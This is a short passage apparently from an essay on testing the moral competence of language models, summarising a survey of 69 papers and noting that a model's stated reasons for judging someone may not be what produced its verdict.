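Few researchers have tested whether a model asks for a missing fact, such as whether Ruth faced an audit. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts and 33 asked for justifications, but only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Most tests present a fixed story and allow a single reply, so the model has no chance to ask.

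If a language model passed tests like these across many cases, it would be reasonable to say it can judge persons, groups and rules, even though nobody had written down its standards. The lack of written standards would still matter to the people it judged. A patient who disagreed with MedEthEx could find the exact condition that produced its verdict and argue against it. If a language model called Ruth dishonest, she could ask for its reasons, but she couldn't be sure that those reasons had produced the verdict.
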